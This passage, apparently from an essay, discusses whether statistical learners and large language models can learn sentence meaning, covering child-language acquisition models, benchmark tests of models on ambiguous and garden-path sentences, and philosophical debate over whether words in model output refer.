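| Kam and colleagues' | as spelled | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Kam and colleagues' | marked apart | 20 | 38 | 42 |

The like-for-like falls are from 87 to 20 and from 96 to 69. The paper describes a fall from 96 to 20, but those figures come from different sets of sentences. A trigram model did no better, falling from 95 to 74 on the original sentences.

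One could reply that children also hear the two words as the same, so a learner may fairly use the coincidence. Kam and colleagues allowed that it might help a child get started, but they had no evidence either way. Even if it does, it would not help in a language whose relative words sound nothing like its question words.

Reali and Christiansen's other learner was a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It too received parts of speech instead of words. After the sequence for "Is the boy who", it predicted a verb with a strength of 0.23 and an adjective with 0.03, so it correctly favoured "is" over "hungry". When Berwick and colleagues trained such networks, the figures were 0.184 and 0.055. They then gave the networks only the pronoun and got 0.173 and 0.055. The networks were relying almost entirely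 on the last item, and in the training data a verb followed a pronoun 2,504 times and an adjective only 250 times.

A perfect score would not have answered the argument from missing readings either. "Are men who married like women?" is a good English question, but it can't mean "Do men who are married like women?" A method that compares a good string with a bad one can't detect the missing reading, because there is no bad string.

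### Whether learning strings is a sensible first step

Clark replied in the comments under Pietroski's blog post. He accepted that matching the right set of strings is too weak a goal, but disputed the inference that work on strings is irrelevant. He argued that learning structures is a very hard problem, that learning strings is easier and better defined, and that a learner that acquires the right structures will necessarily accept the right strings. Scientists ordinarily solve the simpler problem first, he said.

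Pietroski answered that the simpler problem might be a different problem. He saw no reason to think that children learn to sort strings into good and bad except as a by-product of learning to connect sounds with meanings. He also doubted that the set of English strings is well defined and asked whether "The child seems sleeping" belongs to it.

Clark is right that failure on strings rules a learner out, and Pietroski and his co-authors use that test when they object to "eagles eat apples apples". But a learner that succeeds could still have any of the four grammars of the miniature language. Work on strings can therefore eliminate theories of how children learn, but a theory that passes must still account for interpretation.

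Perfors and colleagues do not deny the premises either. They wrote that it was not their place to debate with Chomsky what he had originally intended, and that they were not trying to explain how children learn to form questions. They disputed the claim that children must be born knowing that sentences have nested phrases because they can't learn it from speech. They can be right about that even if the missing readings remain unexplained.

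### Learning from sentences paired with meanings

The reply most relevant to meaning is that statistical learning need not be limited to strings. This contradicts the second premise as a claim about statistical learners in general, but not as a claim about the three in the paper. A year before the paper appeared, Kwiatkowski, Zettlemoyer and colleagues described a program that learns a probabilistic grammar from sentences paired with formal representations of their meaning (*Inducing Probabilistic CCG Grammars from Logical Form with Higher-Order Unification*, 2010). Computer scientists call this task semantic parsing.

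*A Probabilistic Model of Syntactic and Semantic Acquisition from Child-Directed Utterances* (Kwiatkowski, Goldwater and colleagues, 2012) applied the approach to how children learn language, and *Bootstrapping Language Acquisition* (Abend, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2017) developed it further. The 2017 program receives real utterances addressed to a child, Eve, once each and in the order she heard them. Each utterance comes with several possible meanings, only one of them correct, to imitate a child who can partly guess from the situation what an adult is saying. Nobody tells the program which word carries which part of the meaning.

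Suppose the program receives "Bambi is home" with the meaning home(bambi). "Bambi" might name the deer and "is home" the state he is in, or it might be the other way round. The program considers every way of dividing up the sentence and its meaning, and gives each a share of the credit according to how probable it currently is. Its estimates for words resemble the smoothed estimates of a bigram model:

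P(word | meaning) = (times seen together + α × base) / (times meaning seen + α)

Here "base" is a small starting probability for every word and α sets how much it counts. Take α as 1 and base as 0.01, and ignore the grammar. After the first sentence, each division gets half the credit, so "Bambi" has half a count with the deer and half with being at home. Then comes "Bambi is asleep", with the meaning asleep(bambi):

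- "Bambi" is the deer and "is asleep" the state: 0.51/2 × 0.01/1 = 0.00255
- "Bambi" is the state and "is asleep" the deer: 0.01/1 × 0.01/2 = 0.00005

The correct division now gets 98% of the credit, after two sentences.

Abend and colleagues found that their program reproduced several things observed in children, including sudden jumps in learning, faster word learning as vocabulary grows, and an early preference for nouns over verbs. It could also use grammar it had already learned to work out what a new word meant from a single sentence. Children did the same in an experiment by Cynthia Fisher and colleagues, in which they saw an elephant hand a ball to a rabbit. Those who heard "the elephant is biffing the rabbit" thought "biffing" meant giving, and those who heard "the rabbit is biffing the elephant" thought it meant receiving.

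*A Language-agnostic Model of Child Language Acquisition* (2024) describes a version that learned from Hebrew as well as English. Mahon, Johnson and Steedman (2025), in *Modelling Child Learning and Parsing of Long-range Syntactic Dependencies*, extended the approach to questions such as "What did you lose?", in which "what" is the object of "lose", at the other end of the sentence. Such questions make up 21.6% of the utterances in their data. After training, their program can work out the meanings of new sentences from the words alone much more accurately than the earlier model could.

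These programs start with a good deal of help. Their meanings come from an annotated corpus, and Mahon and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of these meanings is somewhat like that of English. A representation that already specifies who lost what supplies part of what a child has to discover. The programs are also given the rules for combining phrases, which allow only neighbouring phrases to join. Mahon and colleagues assume that these rules are innate, while Abend and colleagues leave open whether they are specific to language.

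Those rules exclude many of the readings a sentence cannot have. In this kind of grammar, the "did" of "What did you lose?" combines with a noun phrase and then with the verb phrase after it. If "can" behaves the same way, then in "Can eagles that fly eat?" it combines with "eagles that fly" and then with "eat", and cannot combine with the "fly" inside the noun phrase. The rules the program starts with, rather than anything it learned, exclude the reading in which "can" goes with "fly", and Chomsky's side could readily accept that.

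A learner that receives meanings could in principle also infer, from nobody using a reading, that the sentence lacks it. Suppose grammar C from the miniature language gives each of its two readings a probability of 1/2, and grammar D gives each of its three readings 1/3. Each use of the sentence with one of the two English readings then favours C by a factor of 3/2, and after 20 such uses the factor is about 3,300. Perfors and colleagues used the same preference for tighter grammars on strings. Applied to meanings, it directly challenges the claim that experience could not teach children what a sentence can't mean.

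It needs enough examples, though, and the learner has to know what the speaker meant each time. Questions like the eagle question, with an auxiliary inside a relative clause and another at the front, are rare. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that they make up 0.045% to 0.068% of the sentences that adults address to children, or about one in 1,500 to 2,200. A child would have to learn the pattern mostly from other sentences that obey the same constraint, and would need some prior idea of which sentences are of the same kind.

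## How current language models interpret sentences

In 2011 Berwick, Chomsky and their co-authors could object that researchers had tested statistical learners on strings but never on meanings. Those learners had no way to produce an interpretation of a sentence. Anyone can now ask a chatbot what a sentence means, whether it has a second reading, and whether it has a third reading that English rules out.

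### Predictions and spot checks from 2023

Within four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote in *The false promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay, that such a program might misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to". The sentence means that there is no point in talking to John. It can't mean that John refuses to talk to other people, though "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" does mean that he refuses to talk to Bill.

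The essay warned that a program could misinterpret sentences by false analogy. "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate," which still means that John ate something. A program that applied the same pattern to "John is too stubborn to talk to" would wrongly interpret it to mean that John won't talk to somebody or other.

In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, a blog post he wrote while on leave at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that Chomsky and his co-authors had never checked their claim about "John is too stubborn to talk to." He had tried the sentence that morning, and ChatGPT seemed to decide correctly from the context whether it was a whole sentence or a fragment. This does not quite address the question the essay raised, because a program could recognize a whole sentence and still take it to mean that John refuses to talk.

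A reader of the post replied that the essay was about ChatGPT's capacities, and that the model's output only seemed to come from something that had interpreted the sentence. Aaronson answered that, by this standard, the models programmers use only seem to write working code. But the essay also made a prediction about ChatGPT's output, which can be checked against what the model actually writes.

Later that year Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) reported their own tests in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*. "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken will eat or that it will be eaten. Google's sentence parser treated the chicken as the eater. When they asked ChatGPT whether the sentence was ambiguous, it took the chicken to be the food. When they replaced "chicken" with "children", ChatGPT did report the ambiguity and described it as disturbing.

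Bever and colleagues also tried a two-sentence story, "The white rabbit jumped from behind the bushes ..." People take the rabbit, the animal and "he" to be the same creature, and so did ChatGPT. When the two sentences are swapped, people take the animal and the rabbit to be different creatures, but ChatGPT did not. Bever and colleagues conclude that such errors "cannot be diagnosed nor fixed" because nobody could know which of the billions of parameters to adjust. They don't report how many people they asked or how often ChatGPT answered this way.

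The linguist Sandiway Fong, one of the four authors, tested ChatGPT on more sentences in *The Generative enterprise is alive* (Fong 2024), which he submitted in June 2023. He asked it about "The mechanic who fixed the car carefully packed his tools", in which "carefully" can describe either the fixing or the packing. One answer satisfied him, but another fell well short of what people can do, even after he hinted at what he wanted. ChatGPT also misunderstood "Are eagles that fly swimming?" and answered the ungrammatical "Are eagles that swimming fly?" as though nothing were wrong with it.

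Fong also ran the mechanic sentence through several parsers. Two from Stanford disagreed about whether "carefully" described the fixing or the packing. An older parser listed its five best analyses, which included both readings. So a program that gives one reading of a sentence may still be able to produce the other.

None of these checks measures how often a program gets such sentences right. A program that answers correctly nine times in ten is only 1.8 times as likely to get a single answer right as one that guesses at random between two answers (0.9 / 0.5), but it is about 357 times as likely to get ten right in a row (0.9¹⁰ / 0.5¹⁰). The chicken sentence is also a stock example in linguistics, so ChatGPT may have been trained on discussions of it.

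In 2023, Alisa Liu and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests of how well language models handle ambiguity. They asked GPT-4, then the strongest model, to spell out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted 32% of its answers, compared with 90% of the interpretations in the researchers' own dataset.

A model's wrong answer can have at least three explanations. The model may not represent the sentence's structure. It may represent the structure but answer based on what usually happens. Or the question or the scoring may be faulty, and the answer reasonable. ChatGPT's trouble with "The chicken is ready to eat" seems to fit the second explanation, because a model that could not represent the sentence's two possible structures should also have failed on "The children are ready to eat," which has the same two.

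### Who deceived whom

Recent models do better than people on the best-known systematic test. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* for two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, o1-mini (2024) and GPT-5 (2025).

The test came from a 2024 paper by Vittoria Dentella, Evelina Leivada and colleagues, who concluded that the models of the time were insensitive to underlying meaning. Each question follows a sentence or two about people. One item states that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. To answer, a reader has to work out who deceived whom in an active and a passive clause. People were right 90% of the time and outscored every model tested.

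Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to 120 new people. Half of them saw each question together with its statement and scored 85%. The rest saw the question only after the statement had disappeared, and scored 73%. Two models from the original study scored between the two groups. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports 76% for Falcon-180B and 81% for GPT-4. Whether these older models understood the statements "as well as" people therefore depends on whether people may reread. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the version without rereading, because people usually hear a sentence once. But the models had the whole text available, and the people who did too scored higher than both models. The choice doesn't matter for the newer o1-mini, which answered every question correctly.

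This improvement also counts against the claim that nobody can fix such errors. Developers eliminated the errors on this test by training new models, not by finding and correcting a faulty parameter.

Part of the original gap came from the test itself. In one item, Cleo kisses Alice, Mary kisses both of them, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is no, but somebody who assumes that people tend to return kisses might well say yes. Kissing, hugging or greeting comes up in 40% of the questions, and both people and the weakest models made more errors on those questions.

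The scoring of longer answers had problems too. When asked whether Molly had hugged John, one model replied that the text did not give enough information. This is strictly true, but the original study counted it as an error. Rakshit and colleagues showed 840 longer answers to new judges and changed a verdict only if at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. The judges accepted 191 answers that the original study had marked wrong and rejected 54 that it had marked right, a net gain for the models of 137 answers, or 16 percentage points.

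A model's written answers may also fail to reflect what its network has computed. For Llama-2-70B, one of the original models, Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each question. The correct answer was more probable every time, even though the model's written answers had often been wrong. This is good evidence that the network represented who did what to whom.

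Leivada's group has since put the same questions to people and models in twelve languages. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all older than GPT-5, against 40 native speakers of each language. Some of the estimated accuracies were:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
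|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| English | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Greek | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Japanese | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The objection about kisses cannot explain the Japanese results. People scored higher in Japanese than in any other language, so the questions were clear, but DeepSeek-V3 scored no better than chance. It was nearly as accurate as people in Spanish, so what it had learned about who does what to whom did not carry over fully to Japanese, which has a different script and grammar and perhaps less training text.

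### Answers that go beyond the words

The same group also tested an inference that people draw from the situation. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sentences with "if". In one example, Mary says that Paul will get 50 euros if he mows the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. People nearly always conclude that Paul got nothing. In another, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John is not hungry. People often conclude that there is pizza anyway.

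In formal logic neither conclusion follows, because "if p then q" leaves q open when p is false. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed this logic and so scored badly on both kinds of question. Eight others interpreted every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer for the lawn but not for the pizza. Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn questions and 17% of the pizza questions. Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning accurately but miss what context adds.

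That is a fair description of the results, though the pizza questions are a weak standard because people gave the expected answer only 57% of the time. A model whose answer is that the text leaves the matter open has not misread the sentence. As with Molly and John, the score reflects a disagreement about how much to infer beyond what the sentence states.

### Sentences that mislead readers

Some sentences lead readers to an interpretation that the grammar excludes, which makes them closer to the 2011 examples. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models and a large group of people on seven kinds of difficult sentence. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, then had five seconds to answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five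 of the kinds, with 40 or 45 sentences of each. GPT-5 answered once with little reasoning and once with a lot.

| Example | Question and expected answer | People | GPT-5, little reasoning | GPT-5, much reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? No | 13 | 32 | 87 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? No | 30 | 45 | 92 |
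| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? No | 42 | 65 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? The teacher | 32 | 98 | 98 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? Yes | 28 | 83 | 82 |

The first three are garden-path sentences, which lead a reader to assume a structure that turns out to be wrong, as in "After the singer left the stage went dark". Many people never discard their first interpretation. GPT-5 also has trouble with these sentences unless it reasons at length.

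Some of those errors may come from flaws in the questions. A policeman who saw that the lights were off presumably did see the lights, and a man hunting in the woods may have been hunting that deer. But Amouyal and colleagues also tested matching sentences without the misleading structure, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", and most models, like people, did better on those. A flawed question would cause as many errors after either sentence, so the structure must account for part of the difference.

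The head injury sentence shows the opposite pattern. Taken literally, it means that every head injury may be ignored. People rely on plausibility and read it as advice not to ignore any head injury, while GPT-5 gives the literal meaning more than 80% of the time.

People's low scores are not evidence that they don't know English. They read under time pressure, and Chomsky has long distinguished speakers' knowledge of a language from their performance on a given occasion. Bever and colleagues say that neural networks ignore this distinction, but it should apply to models too. If GPT-5 misreads the deer sentence in a quick answer and reads it correctly after more reasoning, the first error does not show that the model could not interpret the structure.

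Extra reasoning also helped a model with a different kind of ambiguity, in words such as "this" or "there", which refer to different things depending on the situation. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 0.31 with minimal reasoning to 0.81 with medium reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from 2026, scored at least 0.97 at every setting.

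### Bicycles that whistle at airplanes

One can test directly for the plausibility shortcut by keeping a sentence's structure and changing how sensible it is. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) did this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* with CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions about 360 sentences that each have one to six nested clauses. Half of the sentences describe likely events, such as a truck hitting a car. The other half pair each noun with a verb that belongs to another noun, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied".

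A reader who relied only on structure would do equally well on both halves. The figures below are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easiest questions, such as "What did the bicycle do?", with and without a mode in which it reasons before it answers:

| Nested clauses | Likely events | Unlikely events | Likely events, with reasoning | Unlikely events, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
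| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

Without reasoning, the accuracy gap between likely and unlikely events grows from 4 points to 38 as the nesting gets deeper. The model was evidently using what trucks and bicycles usually do to fill in the parts of the structure it had lost. It still kept some of the structure, because it did better than guessing, which would be right about one time in seven for a sentence with six nested clauses and therefore seven nouns and seven verbs. With reasoning, the gap almost disappears. The other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also relied on plausibility, but reasoning helped them more with the likely events.

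The models' written reasoning sometimes shows them taking this shortcut. In one sentence, the structure makes the bicycle the thing that "orbited", but Gemini chose "cycled around" because it makes sense for a bicycle. In another, Gemini declined to say who had read a mailman his rights, although the sentence identifies the teacher as the one who did.

When a question asked what followed from a character's involvement, the models did somewhat better on unlikely sentences than on likely ones (20% against 15%), apparently because the likely ones suggested a familiar but wrong chain of events.

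Madhusudan and colleagues grant that their questions don't test structure directly and that swapping verbs also breaks up familiar word combinations. Their comparison with people is too small to settle anything, since 24 volunteers answered questions about eight sentences. The volunteers' accuracy on the likely sentences was 83% at one nested clause, 39% at three and 72% at four. In the study by Amouyal and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 98% on sentences with two nested clauses, which suggests that newer models fail only at deeper nesting, if they fail at all at the depths people use.

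### Drawing both structures

An answer about the bicycle reveals the structure only indirectly, but one can also ask a model to write the structure out. For *Large linguistic models* (2023), a study they later extended to newer models, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes wrote 30 ambiguous sentences that could not have been in any model's training data. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1 to say whether each sentence was ambiguous and, if so, to draw a tree for each reading. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the trees, and the majority decided.

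One of the sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted somebody thrown out or that she wanted a plaster cast removed. The words "cast out" form a unit in the first reading, and "her cast" does in the second. The model o1 described both readings and drew two broadly correct syntax trees. GPT-4 gave two versions of the first reading and missed the second. Over the 30 sentences, o1 scored 0.63, and no other model scored above 0.33.

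All four models correctly classified nearly every sentence as ambiguous, but every sentence in the set was ambiguous, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored perfectly.

Poor trees are weak evidence that a model lacks the two readings, since most English speakers understand "Eliza wanted her cast out" both ways and could not draw a tree for either. Good trees are better evidence that a model has both readings, although it could in principle learn to draw trees from textbooks and never use them when it reads. o1's advantage was even larger on sentences in which a word has moved from its usual place. It drew 28 of 30 correctly, while the other models each drew six to eight. The 30 sentences included some like "When do you think she will arrive?", where "when" goes with "arrive", and others like "Darcy is easy to please".

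### Learning "let alone"

The results so far come from models trained on far more text than any person could read. They don't show whether a model can learn to interpret sentences from as much language as a child hears, which matters for any argument about how children learn language.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) studies four rare expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that tiny rocks are easier to lift than huge ones. The paper tests whether a model gives more probability to a following sentence that agrees with this than to one that says tiny rocks are harder to lift.

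A model could pass just by knowing about rocks, without understanding "let alone". The researchers therefore repeated each test with "or" in place of "let alone", and counted a success only if the model's preference for the right word was stronger with "let alone". For example, if "easier" is 8 times as probable as "harder" after the sentence with "or", the model passes only if the ratio is larger, say 20, after the sentence with "let alone".

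One study tested 36 models on expressions such as "let alone". Even very small models had learned the grammar, for example that "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is wrong without a negative. On meaning, models with fewer than about 400 million parameters mostly did no better than chance, while a few larger ones scored above 90%. The researchers also tested the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12b at successive points in its training. It learned the grammar early and the meaning much later, around the time it was improving on questions about physical objects. It even took "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" to imply that huge rocks are easier to lift, although judging by plausibility alone would have given the opposite answer.

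Every model trained on about as much language as a person hears while growing up failed the tests of meaning. The tested expressions are rare at that scale, but they do occur. "Let alone" appears about 4,300 times per billion words in one model's training text and about 8,600 times per billion in a large corpus of American English, so 100 million words would contain it about 430 to 860 times. That was enough for small models to learn its form.

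Scivetti and colleagues suggest that children do better than language models because children learn language among people and things, with purposes of their own, while the models have only text. They may be right, but their experiment does not rule out the possibility that the child-scale models failed because they were too small. When they considered number of parameters and amount of text together, only the number of parameters clearly mattered.

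### What the 2011 argument would still ask

GPT-5's answers about the deer and the chef are evidence of the kind of knowledge that Berwick and colleagues said tests on strings could not show. The grammar rules out the tempting answer, and GPT-5 rejects that answer when given time.

A stricter test would also ask about readings that a sentence lacks, and would include sentences with only one reading. For example, "The senator called the donor from Texas" can mean that the donor is from Texas or that the call was made from Texas, but not that the senator is from Texas. A model that accepts all three readings has learned that sentences can be ambiguous but not what limits the ambiguity. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake with the sentence about Eliza. One of its two readings had Eliza wanting to throw somebody out herself, but the sentence means only that she wanted it done.

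Even a perfect score by a large language model would not show that children can learn these constraints from the language they hear. Large models train on linguistics textbooks, internet arguments about ambiguity and explanations of jokes, but nobody explains to a three-year-old why "Darcy is easy to please" can't mean that Darcy easily pleases others. Their success shows that the constraints can be learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about the constraints themselves. The 2011 argument was about children, and the models trained on about as much language as a child hears are the ones that failed on "let alone".

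Critics also asked why the readings are missing. A model may reject the reading "the senator is from Texas" because the text it learned from never uses the sentence that way. This explains why the model rejects the reading, and perhaps why an English-speaking child does, but not why English lacks it or why other languages have similar limits. Bever and colleagues support this argument with rules that no human language uses, such as rules that depend on a word's position in the sentence regardless of phrases. They say neural networks learn such rules easily. People can learn them too, but in an experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, they did so without the activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in grammar, that accompanied learning the rules of a real language.

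The claim about networks is at least partly wrong. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English, some with unnatural word orders, and the models learned them less well than English. If networks learn some rules less well than others, researchers can ask which part of their design causes this, and whether it also makes them exclude the readings that people exclude.

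## Whether words in machine-written text refer to things

Even if a model found exactly the readings that English allows for "The senator called the donor from Texas", that would not settle whether "Texas" refers to a place in text the model wrote. The best-known argument that it doesn't comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and from Bender and Koller, not from Chomsky.

People often run together three different claims about such text:

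- The output refers: the word "Texas" in the text stands for Texas.
- The model refers: it uses the word to pick out Texas, as a speaker does.
- The model understands: it knows what it is writing about.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald use a photocopier to distinguish whether the words in a text refer to things from whether the machine that produced the text does. On a photocopied page of a biography, "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, though the photocopier itself does not refer to him and has no knowledge of him.

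### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself, and not just to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. The programs he had in mind applied rules to symbols according to their shape. He compared them to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every entry leads to more Chinese characters and never to a horse or a tree.

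Harnad proposed connecting some of a system's symbols to its senses. The system would store images of what its sensors detect, along with the features that let it sort those images into categories. If it could already recognize horses and stripes, it could then learn "zebra" from a description. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one representation to another and doesn't explain what makes the stored image an image of a horse. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of a recording. That model would connect "horse" with the look and sound of horses, but it would only have richer information about horses than a text-only model, not more direct contact with them. Harnad could answer that his system has its own sensors, so real horses would cause its images. But then the causal connection,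 rather than the images, would explain why "horse" refers to horses.

Bender and Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. By form they mean any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth. By meaning they mean a relation between form and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to communicate. They illustrate the difference with a story:

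1. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable.
2. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding statistical patterns in the signals, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers the messages itself, using the patterns it has found.
4. It gets by until a castaway asks about building a coconut catapult. The octopus has come across signals for coconuts but never a coconut, and it cannot give a useful answer.

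The argument behind the story has roughly this form:

1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. The training data of a text-only model contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn from data what the data do not contain.
4. So a text-only model cannot learn meaning.

The catapult example is a prediction about behaviour, and it has not held up for language models, which often give sensible answers to such questions. However, the octopus learned only from two people's messages, while a large language model trains on many descriptions of ropes, levers and coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore change the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. Their octopus answers everything well, yet its signals still seem to have no meaning of their own. No test of a model's answers could count against this version, because the intuition that the signals lack meaning does not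 depend on a wrong answer.

The numbered argument is also about what a model can learn, and Mandelkern and Linzen point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that this is a separate question from whether its words refer. To conclude that "coconut" in the output refers to nothing, one must also assume that a word refers only if whoever produced it has learned what it refers to. Most of the replies deny this assumption. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead deny that meaning has to involve anything outside language.

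### Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen compare two appearances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in that shape. In the other, Luke, a logic student, sends it as a text message. The trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

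Suppose Luke first hears of Peano in a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats the claim in a message. His message is false, so his "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the only thing Luke has read about him is true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

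Externalist philosophers argue that a word refers through its history. In Saul Kripke's simplified picture, someone names a thing, others pick up the name, and each use inherits its reference from earlier ones. Hilary Putnam added that ordinary speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech may point at an elm and say "This is a beech". The sentence is false, so "beech" refers to beeches even when that person uses it. Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers seems like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about "water" but used the word for different liquids.

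If externalists are right, the premise that training data contain only form is misleading, because people have used those forms to refer. The histories of those uses connect the words to things even if a model has no access to the histories. Suppose a model trains on the article Luke read and then writes "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Its "Peano" can refer to Peano, as Luke's does, if the model belongs to the community of speakers that passed the name down. Mandelkern and Linzen think the real question is whether models belong to such communities, and they do not claim to have settled it.

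In one thought experiment, a person called Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages he composes by thought. If Izzy learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would presumably say that he had referred to Peano. The octopus is in nearly the same position, since it also learns only from messages, yet it prompts the opposite reaction. This may be because Izzy is a human being who sends messages to get what he wants, such as "Get me out of here!", while the octopus only continues a pattern. Izzy's case is good evidence that isolation alone does not prevent reference, but it does not show that a language model resembles Izzy more than it resembles the octopus.

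Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that the words in a language model's output refer to things. They set aside whether the model itself refers to things, and allow that it may be totally incompetent about the facts.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend a more radical externalism. They imagine a credit-scoring system, SmartCredit, that gives a bank customer called Lucie a score of 550, and the bank therefore refuses her a mortgage. SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness and not just a number. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the system's causal history, and do not require the system to have beliefs or intentions. They propose that when a system uses a name, it can refer to the main source of the information it received about that name in training.

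In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) object to the account on which a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the model's information for that name. They point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source for the name is a famous boxer, a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that a model has only one vector for the name, but only the starting vector is the same in every context. Even so, this customer may not appear in the training text, so the account would have to count information from the conversation as well as from training.

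Steffen Koch's view is closer to Kripke's. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch argued in 2025 that proper names and some general terms in a model's output inherit their reference through the training data.

### A model that invents a name

These accounts work best for names that people have already used. Lederman and Mahowald examine how far reference can extend beyond such names if a language model is like a library or a printing press, as the psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued. Such a technology passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions of its own. Its words would refer only derivatively, as the words on a photocopy do.

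Language models write new sentences, unlike a library, which holds sentences that people have already written. To explain how new sentences could have derivative meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with simpler programs. A program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts might copy "Shakespeare", and the copy would refer to the poet. But if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they deny that the string would mean anything as a whole, because it would be a product of chance. Another program replaces every name in a sentence with a random name. It might turn the Shakespeare sentence into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input. They think language models reliably preserve intelligibility. Models trained on text people can understand produce text people can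 understand, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the models respond only to statistics. They imagine a community that writes exactly the strings English speakers write but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on this community's text would end up with the same parameters and produce the same output as one trained on English. That is probably right, but the example changes what the text means while leaving it intelligible to the people who wrote it. To an externalist, it is another Twin Earth case, where the same inner workings go with different references.

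The library comparison works less well for invented names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier reference to copy.

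The words might still get their reference from the people who rated the model's answers, its engineers, the person who typed the request, or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each suggestion. For example, a program that generates random requests could produce this one by chance. Nobody would have intended anything by it, yet the resulting story would still seem to be about Robespierre. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader can also make sense of words the wind has drawn in sand, and those words refer to nothing.

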